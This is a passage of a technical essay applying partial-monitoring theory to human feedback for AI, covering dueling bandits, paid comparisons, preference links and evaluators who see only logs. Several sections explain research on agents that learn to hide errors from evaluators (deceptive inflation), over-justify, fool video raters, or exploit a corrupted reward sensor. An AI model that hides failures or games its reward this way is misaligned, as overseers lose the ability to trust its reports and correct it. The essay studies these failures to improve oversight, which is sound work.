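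Showing both options is a degenerate action, like the survey in the price-setting game, because its loss is always halfway between the losses of showing A twice and showing B twice. Local observability allows the learner to use this action, so the game is easy. If A is better by δ, showing both loses δ/2 per round. If the learner could only show the same option twice, the game would be hopeless.

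Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, note that regret is zero only when the best option duels itself. Such a duel gives the learner no new information, so once it is confident which option is best, it has to stop learning to avoid further regret. Like the cautious learner in apple tasting, it then misses any later change.

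The result also depends on how seeing both answers affects users. If they can keep the better answer and ignore the other with no added loss, showing both has the lowest loss under every outcome, and the two-option game becomes trivial.

### More than two options

With K options there are K(K + 1)/2 different pairs and 2^K outcomes, so four options give 10 actions and 16 outcomes. Gajane and Urvoy prove that the game is still easy. If two pairs have an option k in common, that option cancels out:

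L(j, k) − L(i, k) = ½ · ([i beats j] − [j beats i])

Each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, so a duel between i and j measures the difference. If the pairs have no option in common, the learner can turn one into the other by replacing one option at a time, and two duels measure the total difference.

Local observability also requires these duels to be optimal wherever both pairs are. A pair is optimal only if both its options are among the best, so wherever two pairs are both optimal, all their options are tied for best. Any duel among those options is then optimal too.

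The number of options still affects the regret. According to Gajane and Urvoy, general partial monitoring algorithms guarantee a regret of order K√n at best in this game. The REX3 algorithm, from *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits* (Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot, 2015), has a bound of order √(nK ln K). With K = 100 options, n = 1,000,000 rounds and constants set to 1, that is about 21,000 instead of 100,000. No algorithm can do better than order √(nK), because a dueling algorithm can be used to play an ordinary bandit, where the same limit applies, by pulling two arms and reporting the difference in their rewards to the algorithm.

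REX3 uses exponential weights with a little uniform play, and draws both options independently from the resulting probabilities. It then raises the winner's weight and lowers the loser's, with importance weighting. On average, its update for an option measures how much better that option is than the algorithm's current mix. The algorithm can't estimate an option's value in isolation, but it doesn't need to, because regret depends only on differences in value between options.

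*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) proves that a learner that treats the comparison itself as its reward can have regret that grows in proportion to n. This happens because the easiest way to make the first option win is to pair it with a terrible one, so half of what users see stays terrible. The paper's remedy is to run duels only between policies that could still be the best, choosing the duel whose result is most uncertain.

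### Comparisons that someone has to buy

In the dueling game, comparing two nearly equal options loses almost no reward relative to giving the user only the better one, because the user receives both. A search engine can get comparisons this way by mixing the results of two ranking systems into one list and counting the clicks on each system's results. In RLHF, developers usually pay annotators to compare answers, and each user then gets a single answer.

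That changes the game. Let c be the price of a comparison, measured on the same scale as the loss from a bad answer:

| Action | Both bad | Only A good | Only B good | Both good | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | blank |
| Serve B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | blank |
| Serve A and buy a comparison | 1 + c | c | 1 + c | c | which is better, or a tie |
| Serve B and buy a comparison | 1 + c | 1 + c | c | c | which is better, or a tie |

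Buying a comparison when serving A always adds c to the loss, and likewise for B, so both informative actions are dominated whenever c > 0. Serving A and serving B are neighbours, and neither gives any feedback, so the learner can estimate the difference between their losses only by buying comparisons. The game is therefore hard, with regret of order n^(2/3). No cited paper proves this for bought comparisons, but it follows directly from the classification theorem.

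The earlier calculation for hard games gives an idea of how much to buy. If m comparisons leave an error of about 1/√m per answer, the total cost is about cm + n/√m. For a million answers, the best choices are:

| Price (c) | Comparisons (m) | Spent on comparisons | Cost of remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,300 | 6,300 | 12,600 | 18,900 |
| 0.1 | 29,200 | 2,900 | 5,800 | 8,800 |
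| 0.001 | 630,000 | 630 | 1,260 | 1,890 |

Making comparisons a thousand times cheaper reduces the total only tenfold. Collecting a fixed set of comparisons is worse in the long run, because the error per answer stays the same however many answers the system serves. With 30,000 comparisons, it is about 0.006.

If annotators must choose between two equally good answers and do so at random, the score is still correct on average but much noisier than if they could report a tie. When the answers differ in quality only a tenth of the time, forcing a choice requires about ten times as many comparisons.

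The spam game is still easy when asking for a label carries a loss of at most 1/2, because the label also tells the filter how to classify the current message, which avoids a possible mistake. A comparison can have a similar benefit if the annotator compares the two answers first and the user receives the winner. But the comparison game remains hard if the comparison itself carries any loss.

For example, suppose each comparison adds a loss of 0.2, only A is good in 10% of cases, and only B is good in another 10%. Serving either answer without a comparison is then an avoidable mistake 10% of the time. Comparing first prevents those mistakes, but this reduces the expected loss by only 0.1, so it is not worthwhile for the current user. Yet A and B are exactly tied on average, which is where the learner most needs comparisons to detect a small difference. In the spam game, the two guesses tie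 only when each is wrong half the time, and a label is then worth 1/2. Here, two answers can also tie because they are nearly always equally good, in which case a comparison is worth almost nothing to the current user. If the two answers were never equally good for a user, exactly one would be good each time, and the game would be the spam game again.

### Separating reward from observation

Two-valued options are a crude model of text. The linear version of partial monitoring, which Kirschner and colleagues prefer, describes each action by two separate objects. The reward features φ_a are a list of d numbers that determine how good the action is. The observation map M_a is a matrix that determines what the learner sees. Both work on the same hidden list of weights θ:

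reward = ⟨φ_a, θ⟩  observation = M_a θ + noise

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In a linear bandit, φ_a and M_a are the same, because the learner observes a noisy version of the reward. In a dueling bandit, the reward features of a pair are φ_a + φ_b, and the observation map is φ_a − φ_b.

For instance, three features could describe an answer: the constant 1, the number of correct facts and the number of paragraphs. An answer with five correct facts in four paragraphs has the features (1, 5, 4), and one with three correct facts in one paragraph has (1, 3, 1). The difference is (0, 2, 3), so comparing them provides information about twice the weight of a fact plus three times the weight of a paragraph. The constant cancels out in every comparison, so the learner can't learn its weight, the value of getting any answer at all, by comparing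 answers.

This is harmless as long as the system has to answer. If it may also decline, an option with features (0, 0, 0), the missing constant determines whether a poor answer is better than none, so annotators have to compare some answers with a refusal.

The linear model also covers comparisons that the learner pays for. Serving an answer has reward features, but its observation map is empty, so it gives the learner no feedback. Requesting a comparison adds a cost but has an informative observation map. Kirschner and colleagues discuss a related class of problems, transductive bandits, in which only a separate set of exploratory actions gives feedback.

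For linear dueling with k pairs, *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* gives a regret bound of order √(dn log k). A thousand answers make a million ordered pairs, but log k is only about 14.

### Which comparisons have to exist

Annotators can't compare everything. Some speak only one language or know only one field, and a company may never put certain answers side by side. Kirschner and colleagues represent this as a graph in which each option is a point, with a line between two options if the learner can compare them. To learn the difference between A and C without a direct comparison, it needs a path from one to the other:

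value of A − value of C = (value of A − value of B) + (value of B − value of C)

If no path of comparisons connects two options that could each be the best, the game is hopeless. Suppose one group of annotators compares only legal answers and another compares only medical ones. Adding 10 to the reward of every medical answer would not change any annotator's choices. A reward model may score all the answers on one scale, but the comparisons contain no evidence about how the legal answers should score relative to the medical ones.

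Shared features can sometimes link groups that are not compared directly. If the reward model gives a correct fact the same value in law and medicine, comparisons within either field help to estimate that value. The link between the fields then depends on the assumption that the value is the same in both, and any separate constant added to the reward in each field would still be unknown.

The same problem arises between prompts, since annotators typically compare two answers to the same prompt. These comparisons are enough for choosing an answer to a given prompt, but may not be enough for a system that uses reward scores to decide which of its answers, across all prompts, a person should check.

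Long paths require more comparisons because errors add up. If a path has l links and every comparison is equally noisy, reaching a given accuracy takes about l² times as many comparisons as a direct link would, so a path with five links takes about 25 times as many.

A missing comparison can also make an easy game hard. If A and C are the best options but the learner can compare them only through a bad option B, it has to show B to users to learn which is better. The regret from showing B doesn't shrink as A and C get closer in value. Kirschner and colleagues' regret bound for such games is of order n^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. It also grows with the 2/3 power of the length of the longest path the learner needs, so a path eight times longer raises the bound fourfold.

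### Deciding when to ask

Kirschner and colleagues show that one method, information-directed sampling, achieves nearly the best possible growth rate in all four classes of game, provided there are finitely many actions. In each round it estimates two quantities for every action:

- The gap Δ(a) is the most the action could plausibly lose compared with the best one, given everything the learner has seen.
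- The information gain I(a) measures how much the action's feedback would shrink the set of plausible weights θ.

It then chooses the probabilities of its actions to minimise

(expected gap)² / (expected information gain)

The learner never needs to randomize between more than two actions. Suppose it could lose 0.01 by serving the answer that looks best, which reveals nothing, and 0.5 by buying a comparison, including the price. If it buys with probability p, the expected gap is 0.01 + 0.49p, and the information gain is proportional to p. The ratio of the squared gap to the information gain is smallest at p = 0.01/0.49, or about 2%. If the learner could lose 0.1 by serving the best-looking answer, it would buy a comparison 25% of the time.

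The learner thus requests comparisons less often as it becomes more certain. After m comparisons its uncertainty is about 1/√m, so in each round it requests another with a probability of that order. The number of comparisons after t rounds grows like t^(2/3), which is the right rate for a hard game, and the learner does not need to know the horizon in advance.

The ratio is also central to the regret bound. In every round, the expected gap is the square root of the ratio times the information gain. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gaps over n rounds add up to at most

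√( (sum of the ratios) × (total information gain) )

The total information gain grows only like log n, because the learner has less and less left to learn about the d weights. In an easy game the ratio stays bounded up to logarithmic factors, so the regret is of order √n, again up to logarithmic factors. In a hard game the ratio grows, because a comparison incurs the same regret as before but gives the learner less information. The proof for hard games therefore uses the cube of the gap instead of the square, which gives regret of order n^(2/3). The algorithm can stay the same, since minimising the ratio with the squared gap also nearly minimises the ratio with the cubed gap.

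The standard measure of information counts everything that reduces uncertainty about θ, even if it cannot affect the choice of action. Kirschner and colleagues also give a version that counts only information about the difference between the most optimistic and most pessimistic plausible weights. This version is probably better for human feedback, because distinguishing between answers that nobody would show to users wastes annotators' time.

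### From choices to rewards

Most theory of RLHF assumes that people choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the difference in reward:

probability of preferring x to y = σ(r(x) − r(y))

The function σ is called the link. In the popular Bradley–Terry model, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so people choose the better answer 73% of the time if the difference in reward is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 2. Adding a constant to r changes none of these probabilities, so here too the reward is identifiable only up to a constant.

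Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that comparisons are nearly as good as rewards if the link is known and never too flat. Their method sits between people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It keeps a set of plausible reward functions and one fixed reference attempt at the task. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new attempt, the method does the following:

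1. If all plausible functions nearly agree on the difference between the new attempt and the reference, it returns that difference.
2. Otherwise it asks people to compare the two many times, converts the share of wins into a reward difference by inverting σ, and returns the result.
3. It removes the reward functions that no longer fit.

The number of questions people must answer depends on how complex the reward is and how accurate the result must be, but not on how many attempts the algorithm needs to learn the task. Because every comparison involves the same reference, any two attempts are at most two links apart in the comparison graph.

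The method uses an attempt by a random policy as the reference, and this choice affects how many comparisons it needs. If good attempts beat the reference 99% of the time, estimating a reward difference to a given accuracy takes about 25 times as many comparisons as it would if they won half the time. The link therefore must not be too flat. Wang and colleagues note that with the logistic link their bound can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and they conjecture that a better analysis would avoid this.

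Under the standard ranking model, asking people to rank K answers at once would reduce the number of questions needed by a factor of about K. Wang and colleagues doubt this would hold in practice, because the model treats the comparisons within one person's ranking as independent.

### If the link is wrong

A learner that only has to pick the best of several fixed answers can do without the exact link, because any increasing function puts the answers in the same order. The link matters when the learner has to weigh likely gains against likely losses. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three results, X, Y and Z. People prefer X to Y 70% of the time, Y to Z 80% and X to Z 90.3%. A safe method always produces Y, and a risky one produces X with a probability of 61% and Z otherwise. (The paper prints these two probabilities the other way round, in which case the example doesn't work.) Two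 different links fit the choices:

| | Logistic link | Piecewise linear link |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of X | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| Reward of Y | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of Z | −1.386 | −0.3 |
| Average reward of the risky method | −0.024 | 0.005 |
| Better method | Safe | Risky |

More comparisons of the same kind can't show which method is better, because both links predict the same choices. In partial monitoring terms, a learner that doesn't know the link is in a hopeless game.

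Perfectly reliable annotators make it harder to learn how much better one option is than another. If people always prefer X to Y and Y to Z, their choices reveal the order but not whether X is slightly or far better than Y. In the Bradley–Terry model, we can infer the size of a difference in reward only from how often people choose the lower-reward option.

The finite dueling game seems to need no link, but its two-valued rewards imply one. Gajane and colleagues show that if every value is 0 or 1 and a coin decides ties, the probability that i beats j is

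½ + (average value of i − average value of j)/2

This is a linear link. If a third value of 1/2 is possible, the symbol "A better" could mean a difference of 1/2 or 1, and the game becomes hopeless for the same reason as the earlier game with six outcomes.

### Raters who want different things

Suppose 60% of users prefer a short answer by 1/2, and 40% prefer a thorough one by 1. The short answer wins 60% of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model gives it the higher reward. But the thorough answer is better on average, since 0.4 × 1 is more than 0.6 × 1/2. If both groups' preferences were equally strong, the comparisons would be the same, but the short answer would be better. The model represents a split between groups as uncertainty about a single shared reward.

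Sometimes no reward function fits the choices. A third of raters might rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward function that agreed with all three majorities would have to score A higher than itself. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore stress that a learner can find a best option or a ranking only if the choices are consistent enough with it.

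Individual raters can vary too, for example because their mood changes as they read. Kausik and colleagues model this with hidden internal states that affect the reward. They prove that averaging over the hidden state, given the visible text and actions so far, leaves the value of every policy unchanged. The learner therefore only has to predict the average reaction to what it can observe, although this average still depends on the assumed link. Averaging does not remove the errors of raters who all share the same bias, or who see only part of what the system did.

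When no reward function fits the choices, Wang and colleagues instead look for a von Neumann winner, a policy that may choose at random and wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any other policy. For the three answers above, this policy would give each one a third of the time. When people judge only the final result of a task, the learner can find an approximate winner by running two copies of an algorithm against each other and rewarding each copy when its result is preferred.

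With this goal, the result of a comparison is the payoff itself, so the learner does observe its loss and needs no link. But strength of preference no longer counts. In the example with short and thorough answers, the von Neumann winner always gives the short one, no matter how much the other 40% of users lose.

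## Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In the comparisons so far, the annotator could read both answers in full. When an agent works over many steps, its evaluator often sees much less, such as a log file or a video. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped it and gave positive feedback.

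A small game has the same problem. An agent must install a program, using either a quick script that may fail or a slow method that always works. A broken installation has a loss of 1, and the slow method has a loss of 0.3 for the time it takes. The evaluator reads the log and approves if the log contains no error message.

| Action | Loss if the script would work | Loss if it would fail with an error | Loss if it would fail silently | Evaluator's verdicts, in the same order |
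|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick script | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve, reject, approve |
| Slow method | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | approve, approve, approve |

The first and third outcomes produce the same verdict whichever action the agent takes, but the script is better in the first and worse in the third. The game is therefore not globally observable, which makes it hopeless. Suppose the script fails with an error 10% of the time. If it also fails silently 5% of the time, it loses 0.15 on average and is the better choice. If it fails silently 35% of the time, it loses 0.45 and is the worse one. The evaluator approves 90% of the script's runs in both cases, so over a million installations the agent's regret is at least 75,000 in one of them.

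### Judging what probably happened

In that game, the agent doesn't know whether the script failed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that sees everything it does, while the evaluator sees only part of it. Such an agent can learn to hide things from the evaluator.

In their model, a history is the full sequence of states the agent passes through. Its return G is the sum of the rewards of those states, so a higher return is better. The evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log, and holds a belief B(s | o) about how likely each history s is to have produced it. The evaluator then values the log at its believed return:

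believed return of o = Σₛ B(s | o) · G(s)

The evaluator compares two logs according to the Bradley–Terry model, but with believed returns in place of true ones. Standard RLHF treats each choice as a judgement of the histories themselves. If each history always produces the same log and comparisons are unlimited, RLHF assigns each history the believed return of its log. Training then favours the policy with the highest average believed return. According to Lang and colleagues, the same happens in direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

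For each history, the overestimation error is the amount by which the believed return exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Averaging both errors over the histories that a policy produces gives two ways in which it can compare badly with a reference policy:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if both its average overestimation error and its average believed return are higher than the reference policy's.
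- It shows overjustification if both its average underestimation error and its average true return are lower.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Overjustification is the less obvious failure, because the evaluator ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

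Their theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that is optimal for believed return but not for true return with one that is optimal for true return but not for believed return. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error equals the average believed return minus the average true return. The trained policy has a higher believed return and a lower true return than the truly best policy, so this difference is larger for the trained policy. It must therefore have more overestimation or less underestimation than the truly best policy.

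The theorem classifies failures, but it doesn't predict how often training goes wrong or how much it loses. The paper also proves that nothing would go wrong if the evaluator knew the agent's policy and environment exactly and updated beliefs by Bayes' rule. This would hold even if every log were blank, because the evaluator could work out the policy's average return without looking. Failures arise when evaluators' beliefs don't match what the agent actually does. Evaluators can't always prevent these failures by answering differently. In one of the paper's examples, no way of answering comparisons leads standard training to the best policy.

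### A hidden error message

The paper's main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and may then install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts a further penalty, here set to 1. Successes appear in the log whether or not the agent suppresses errors.

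If a log shows only the drivers, the agent therefore either stopped there, for a return of 1, or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure, for a return of −5. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability they give to the second explanation. The table applies the paper's formulas to two of the cases the paper tests.

| Policy | True return, 50% chance of success | Believed return, 50% suspicion | True return, 10% chance of success | Believed return, 90% suspicion |
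|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the best policy is to install CUDA openly, but training selects the policy that hides errors because it has the highest believed return. The evaluator then overestimates the agent's return by 1.5 on average, which is deceptive inflation. If the evaluator's suspicion exceeded 5/6, installing openly would have the highest believed return, and training would select it instead.

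In the second case, CUDA will probably fail and the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But the evaluator is now so suspicious that stopping looks like a hidden failure. Training therefore leads the agent to attempt CUDA openly, which fails nine times out of ten but makes it clear that the agent is hiding nothing. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true return from 1 to −2.5.

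In the second case, training would not select the correct behavior no matter how suspicious the evaluator was. An agent that hides its errors produces either a visible success or the same log as an agent that stops, so hiding errors always looks better than stopping, as long as CUDA has any chance of installing.

Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by fitting a reward model to the choices of an artificial evaluator. As they varied the suspicion and the penalty, the trained policy switched from hiding errors to installing openly exactly where the formula predicted. This confirms the algebra, but not that people form beliefs this way. For evidence about people, Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which language models misled evaluators with limited time or competence into overrating the models' answers and programs.

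### What the feedback leaves open

Suppose the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs. It can then interpret each choice correctly, as a judgement of what the evaluator thinks happened. Comparisons reveal differences between believed returns, so the learner can rule out every return function that would have produced other choices. Lang and colleagues prove that the remaining ones are exactly those of the form

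G̃ = G + G′ + constant, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

The matrix Γ adds up the rewards of the states in each history, so im Γ is the set of return functions that state rewards can produce. The matrix B averages returns over the evaluator's beliefs, so ker B is the set of changes to the returns that average to zero after every possible log. The paper calls the overlap of these sets the ambiguity. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the comparisons determine the return function up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

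As with mislabelled email, random mistakes at a known rate need not create ambiguity. If the evaluator recognises each of two actions correctly two thirds of the time and otherwise mistakes it for the other, the difference between the returns the evaluator attributes to them is a third of the true difference. A learner that knows the error rate can recover the true difference by multiplying by three.

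A blind spot is worse than random noise. In the CUDA example, a successful run produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback reveals only their average return, which is 11. Both could be worth 11, or a success without suppression could be worth 1 and a success with suppression 21. A learner that settles on the second pair of values will train the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator. When Lang and colleagues gave a learner the evaluator's actual beliefs in the first case from the table, it still chose to hide errors.

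The same learner found the best policy in the second case, but they attribute this to luck because ambiguity remained there too. It also succeeded in two cases of another example, which has no ambiguity even though two histories produce the same log. In that example, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a Python package. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log is the same as when the agent stops after installing Python.

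The learner can get around this because other logs are unambiguous. The evaluator also judges runs in which NumPy visibly fails, some with Python installed first and some without, and the difference between those judgments gives the value of installing Python. If that value is 1, on a scale where doing nothing is worth 0, then stopping after Python is also worth 1. If the evaluator thinks a silent success is 90% likely and values the shared log at 5.5, a silent success must be worth (5.5 − 0.1 × 1)/0.9 = 6. This works only because returns are sums of rewards for states. Without that assumption, any two histories that always share a log would leave ambiguity.

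Modeling the evaluator's beliefs can also make things worse. The paper describes a case with three actions, where the third is the best and the other two are equally good and look alike. Standard RLHF correctly chooses the third. A learner that models the evaluator's beliefs may instead settle on a return function that fits the feedback as well as the true one but ranks one of the worse actions first.

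### How far this agrees with global observability

Global observability and zero ambiguity are both linear conditions. Each holds when the quantity the learner needs is a weighted sum of quantities it can measure.

| | Finite partial monitoring game | Evaluator with known beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner knows | The loss and symbol for every action and outcome | The agent's full history and what the evaluator believes after each log |
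| What it doesn't know | How often each outcome occurs | The reward of each state |
| What it can measure | How often each symbol occurs | Differences in believed return |
| What the condition lets it infer | Differences in loss between neighbouring actions | Differences in return between all histories |

Neither paper makes this comparison, but one can test it by rewriting the evaluator model in the linear form of partial monitoring. The hidden weights θ are the states' rewards. A policy's reward features are its average number of visits to each state, and the observation map of a comparison is the difference in the visits that the evaluator believes took place.

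If there is no ambiguity, the learner can infer the difference in return between any two histories. It can then infer the difference between any two policies, because a policy's return is an average over histories. So zero ambiguity implies global observability, provided the learner can get a comparison of any two logs.

The converse is false, because a game can be globally observable even when there is ambiguity. Suppose power cuts sometimes interrupt the agent's work, and the evaluator can't see them and the agent can't influence them. The feedback then doesn't determine the reward of a power cut, so there is ambiguity. But power cuts are equally likely under every policy, so their reward cancels out when the learner compares policies, and the game can still be globally observable. Global observability is therefore the better test of whether the agent can learn to act well, while zero ambiguity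 guarantees that the learner has recovered everything about the evaluator's values that affects returns.

The CUDA example fails both tests if the learner has no prior knowledge of the rewards. Installing openly and hiding errors are neighbouring policies, and the learner cannot separate the values of their successes by comparing logs.

The ambiguity result assumes unlimited comparisons, whereas the partial monitoring theorem also covers how fast regret must grow over time. A game without ambiguity can't be hopeless, but it may still be hard, for instance if the learner has to take worse actions to get its comparisons.

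### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

No evaluator holds a probability for every possible history of a computer system. Lang and Forré therefore replace histories with features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. Each history has a true list of feature strengths, λ, and each observation has a list of strengths that the evaluator believes are present, ε. The evaluator's values are a list of weights, R, with one weight per feature:

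true return = ⟨λ, R⟩  believed return = ⟨ε, R⟩

To infer the weights, the learner must know which features the evaluator cares about, how strongly each feature is present in every history, and what the evaluator believes after each observation. It may also know something about the weights in advance, such as that two are opposites. For simplicity, the main theory assumes that the evaluator reports believed returns as numbers, and an appendix covers the case where the evaluator makes choices instead.

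Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity about the return function. They prove that a model is complete if the true features of every history are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believes are present in the various observations. This condition can hold even if the evaluator is wrong about some observations.

One of their examples has four features: security flaw, syntax error, simplicity and validity. The evaluator sees four blocks of code. The last is valid but contains a flaw that the evaluator overlooks.

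| Code block | Features the evaluator believes are present |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 3, 0, 2) |
| 4, with an unnoticed flaw | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| 5, added later | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

The evaluator never believes that any of the first four blocks has a security flaw, so their scores are consistent with any weight for a flaw. Instead of remaining uncertain, a standard learner would wrongly conclude that flaws don't matter, because the flawed fourth block scores as well as valid code without a flaw.

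Adding a fifth block with a flaw that the evaluator does notice determines all four weights. If the evaluator scores the fourth block 2 and the fifth −8, validity is worth 2 and a flaw −10. The learner can then correct the evaluator's mistake and value the fourth block at −8 instead of 2.

### If the belief model is wrong

Lang and colleagues prove that if the correct beliefs leave no ambiguity, the error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to the error in the assumed beliefs. But the constant of proportionality can be very large when different return functions lead to almost the same believed returns.

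In the NumPy example, stopping is worth 1 and a silent success is worth 6. If the evaluator thinks a silent success is 90% likely, its believed return for the shared log is 5.5. A learner that assumes the evaluator's figure is 80% then infers that a silent success is worth (5.5 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 6.6. If the evaluator instead thinks a silent success is 10% likely, the believed return is 1.5, and a learner that assumes 5% infers a value of (1.5 − 0.95)/0.05 = 11. The error in the inferred value is eight times as large as in the first case, even though the learner's error about the evaluator's belief is half as large.

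Lang and Forré show how the learner can avoid specifying the evaluator's beliefs exactly, by using a model that covers the true belief model. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and feedback that the other allows. They prove that if the covering model is also complete, any weights that reproduce the feedback give the correct return function.

The two requirements are in tension. A more flexible model is more likely to cover the evaluator's beliefs, but a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the one it covers. Good predictions of the feedback don't prove that a model covers the true one, because a model can correctly predict what evaluators say while misrepresenting what happened.

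In practice, they propose using the internal representations of a large AI model as the features. This would work if a single linear translation turned these representations into the evaluator's features, both for what happened and for what the evaluator believes happened. They take some encouragement from sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. But the paper is theoretical, and whether such a translation exists for an evaluator's mistaken beliefs is an open empirical question.

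### Giving the evaluator more to see

Developers should often show evaluators more, but the additional material has to help evaluators tell apart the cases that look alike. A second camera in the same position as the first would not have helped with the robot hand.

In the CUDA example, solving the model's equations leaves two ambiguities, one between an open success and a success with suppressed error messages, and the other between stopping and hiding a failure. More ordinary logs would resolve neither. Two other observations would be enough if the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs about ordinary logs. In one, the evaluator learns that the agent suppressed messages and succeeded, and in the other, that it hid a failure. Developers could stage both. The evaluator wouldn't need to inspect later runs as closely, because the training system has the full history of each run and could apply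 the inferred rewards to it. Developers could instead show evaluators the commands as well as their output, which would distinguish all the histories in this example and make a belief model unnecessary.

Sometimes timing supplies the missing information. Lang and colleagues give an example with two hidden states that look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time. Suppose the evaluator thinks the first state is 80% likely after a short gap in the log and 50% likely after a long one. The learner then gets two different weighted averages of the same two rewards and can solve for both.

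More output can also backfire if training still ignores the evaluator's beliefs. In the NumPy example, the agent can print a long log that proves the installation succeeded, though the user would rather not see it. When the evaluator doubts that silent installations happen, standard training makes the agent print the log every time, which is another case of overjustification.

Full visibility is not enough if evaluators can't understand what they see. The evaluator who missed the security flaw could see all the code. Letting the evaluator question the agent could help, but Lang and colleagues compare this to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI system to reveal what it knows about the world. Doing this requires a way to query the system's beliefs effectively and translate them into human concepts.

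The timing of an added observation matters here, as it does for audits of released outputs. In the installation game at the start, a test that comes too late to repair anything makes the game hard instead of hopeless, while a test that adds little loss and leaves the agent time to switch to the slow method makes it easy.

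## Evaluators who are wrong together, and audits

Taking a majority vote of several fallible evaluators can reduce errors. If each evaluator misjudges 20% of answers, independently of the others, a majority of five misjudges about 6% and a majority of eleven about 1%. But if all the evaluators make the same mistakes, even a thousand of them still misjudge 20%, and their agreement makes the mistakes harder to notice. Evaluators may share mistakes because they follow the same guidelines, read the same misleading log or are copies of one AI model.

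### A reward signal that can be wrong anywhere

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied an agent whose reward signal may be false. The agent moves between states, and each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. The agent sees only an observed reward, which depends on the true one through a corruption function C:

observed reward in s = C_s(R(s))

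"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward. Random noise would average out over many visits, but this error is the same every time.

Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can do well if every combination of true rewards and corruption is possible. Each world then has a mirrored world, in which the true reward of every state is 1 minus the original and the corruption makes up the difference. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 for baking cakes:

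| | Observed in both worlds | True reward, first world | True reward, mirrored world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The robot loses 0.8 for each step in the shower in the first world and for each step spent baking in the mirrored one. Whatever it does, its regret is at least 0.4 per step in one of the two worlds, which makes the game "hopeless" in the terminology of partial monitoring. In general, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

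Assuming that nearly all of the signal is correct doesn't help much. Everitt and colleagues describe a class of worlds with at most two corrupt states, plenty of good ones, and an agent that can reach any state and stay there. With 100 states that might be corrupt, an agent that maximises the observed reward can still have a regret of 0.99 per step, and so can a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. After exploring, either agent settles on one state. In the worst case, that state is corrupt, and the best true reward is in the other corrupt state, where the observed reward doesn't reveal it.

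Choosing at random limits the damage. A quantilising agent picks a random state from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If at most a fraction f of the states is corrupt and good states are common, its regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √f)², which is about 0.06 for f = 0.1%. The regret still grows linearly, to as much as about 60,000 over a million steps, but this is far less than 990,000.

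### Reports made from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting it, so a robot that observes a false reward in the shower gets no evidence against it. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which the agent can receive a report about one state while in another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful.

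Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt.

| | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | Possible true rewards of states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled feedback | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

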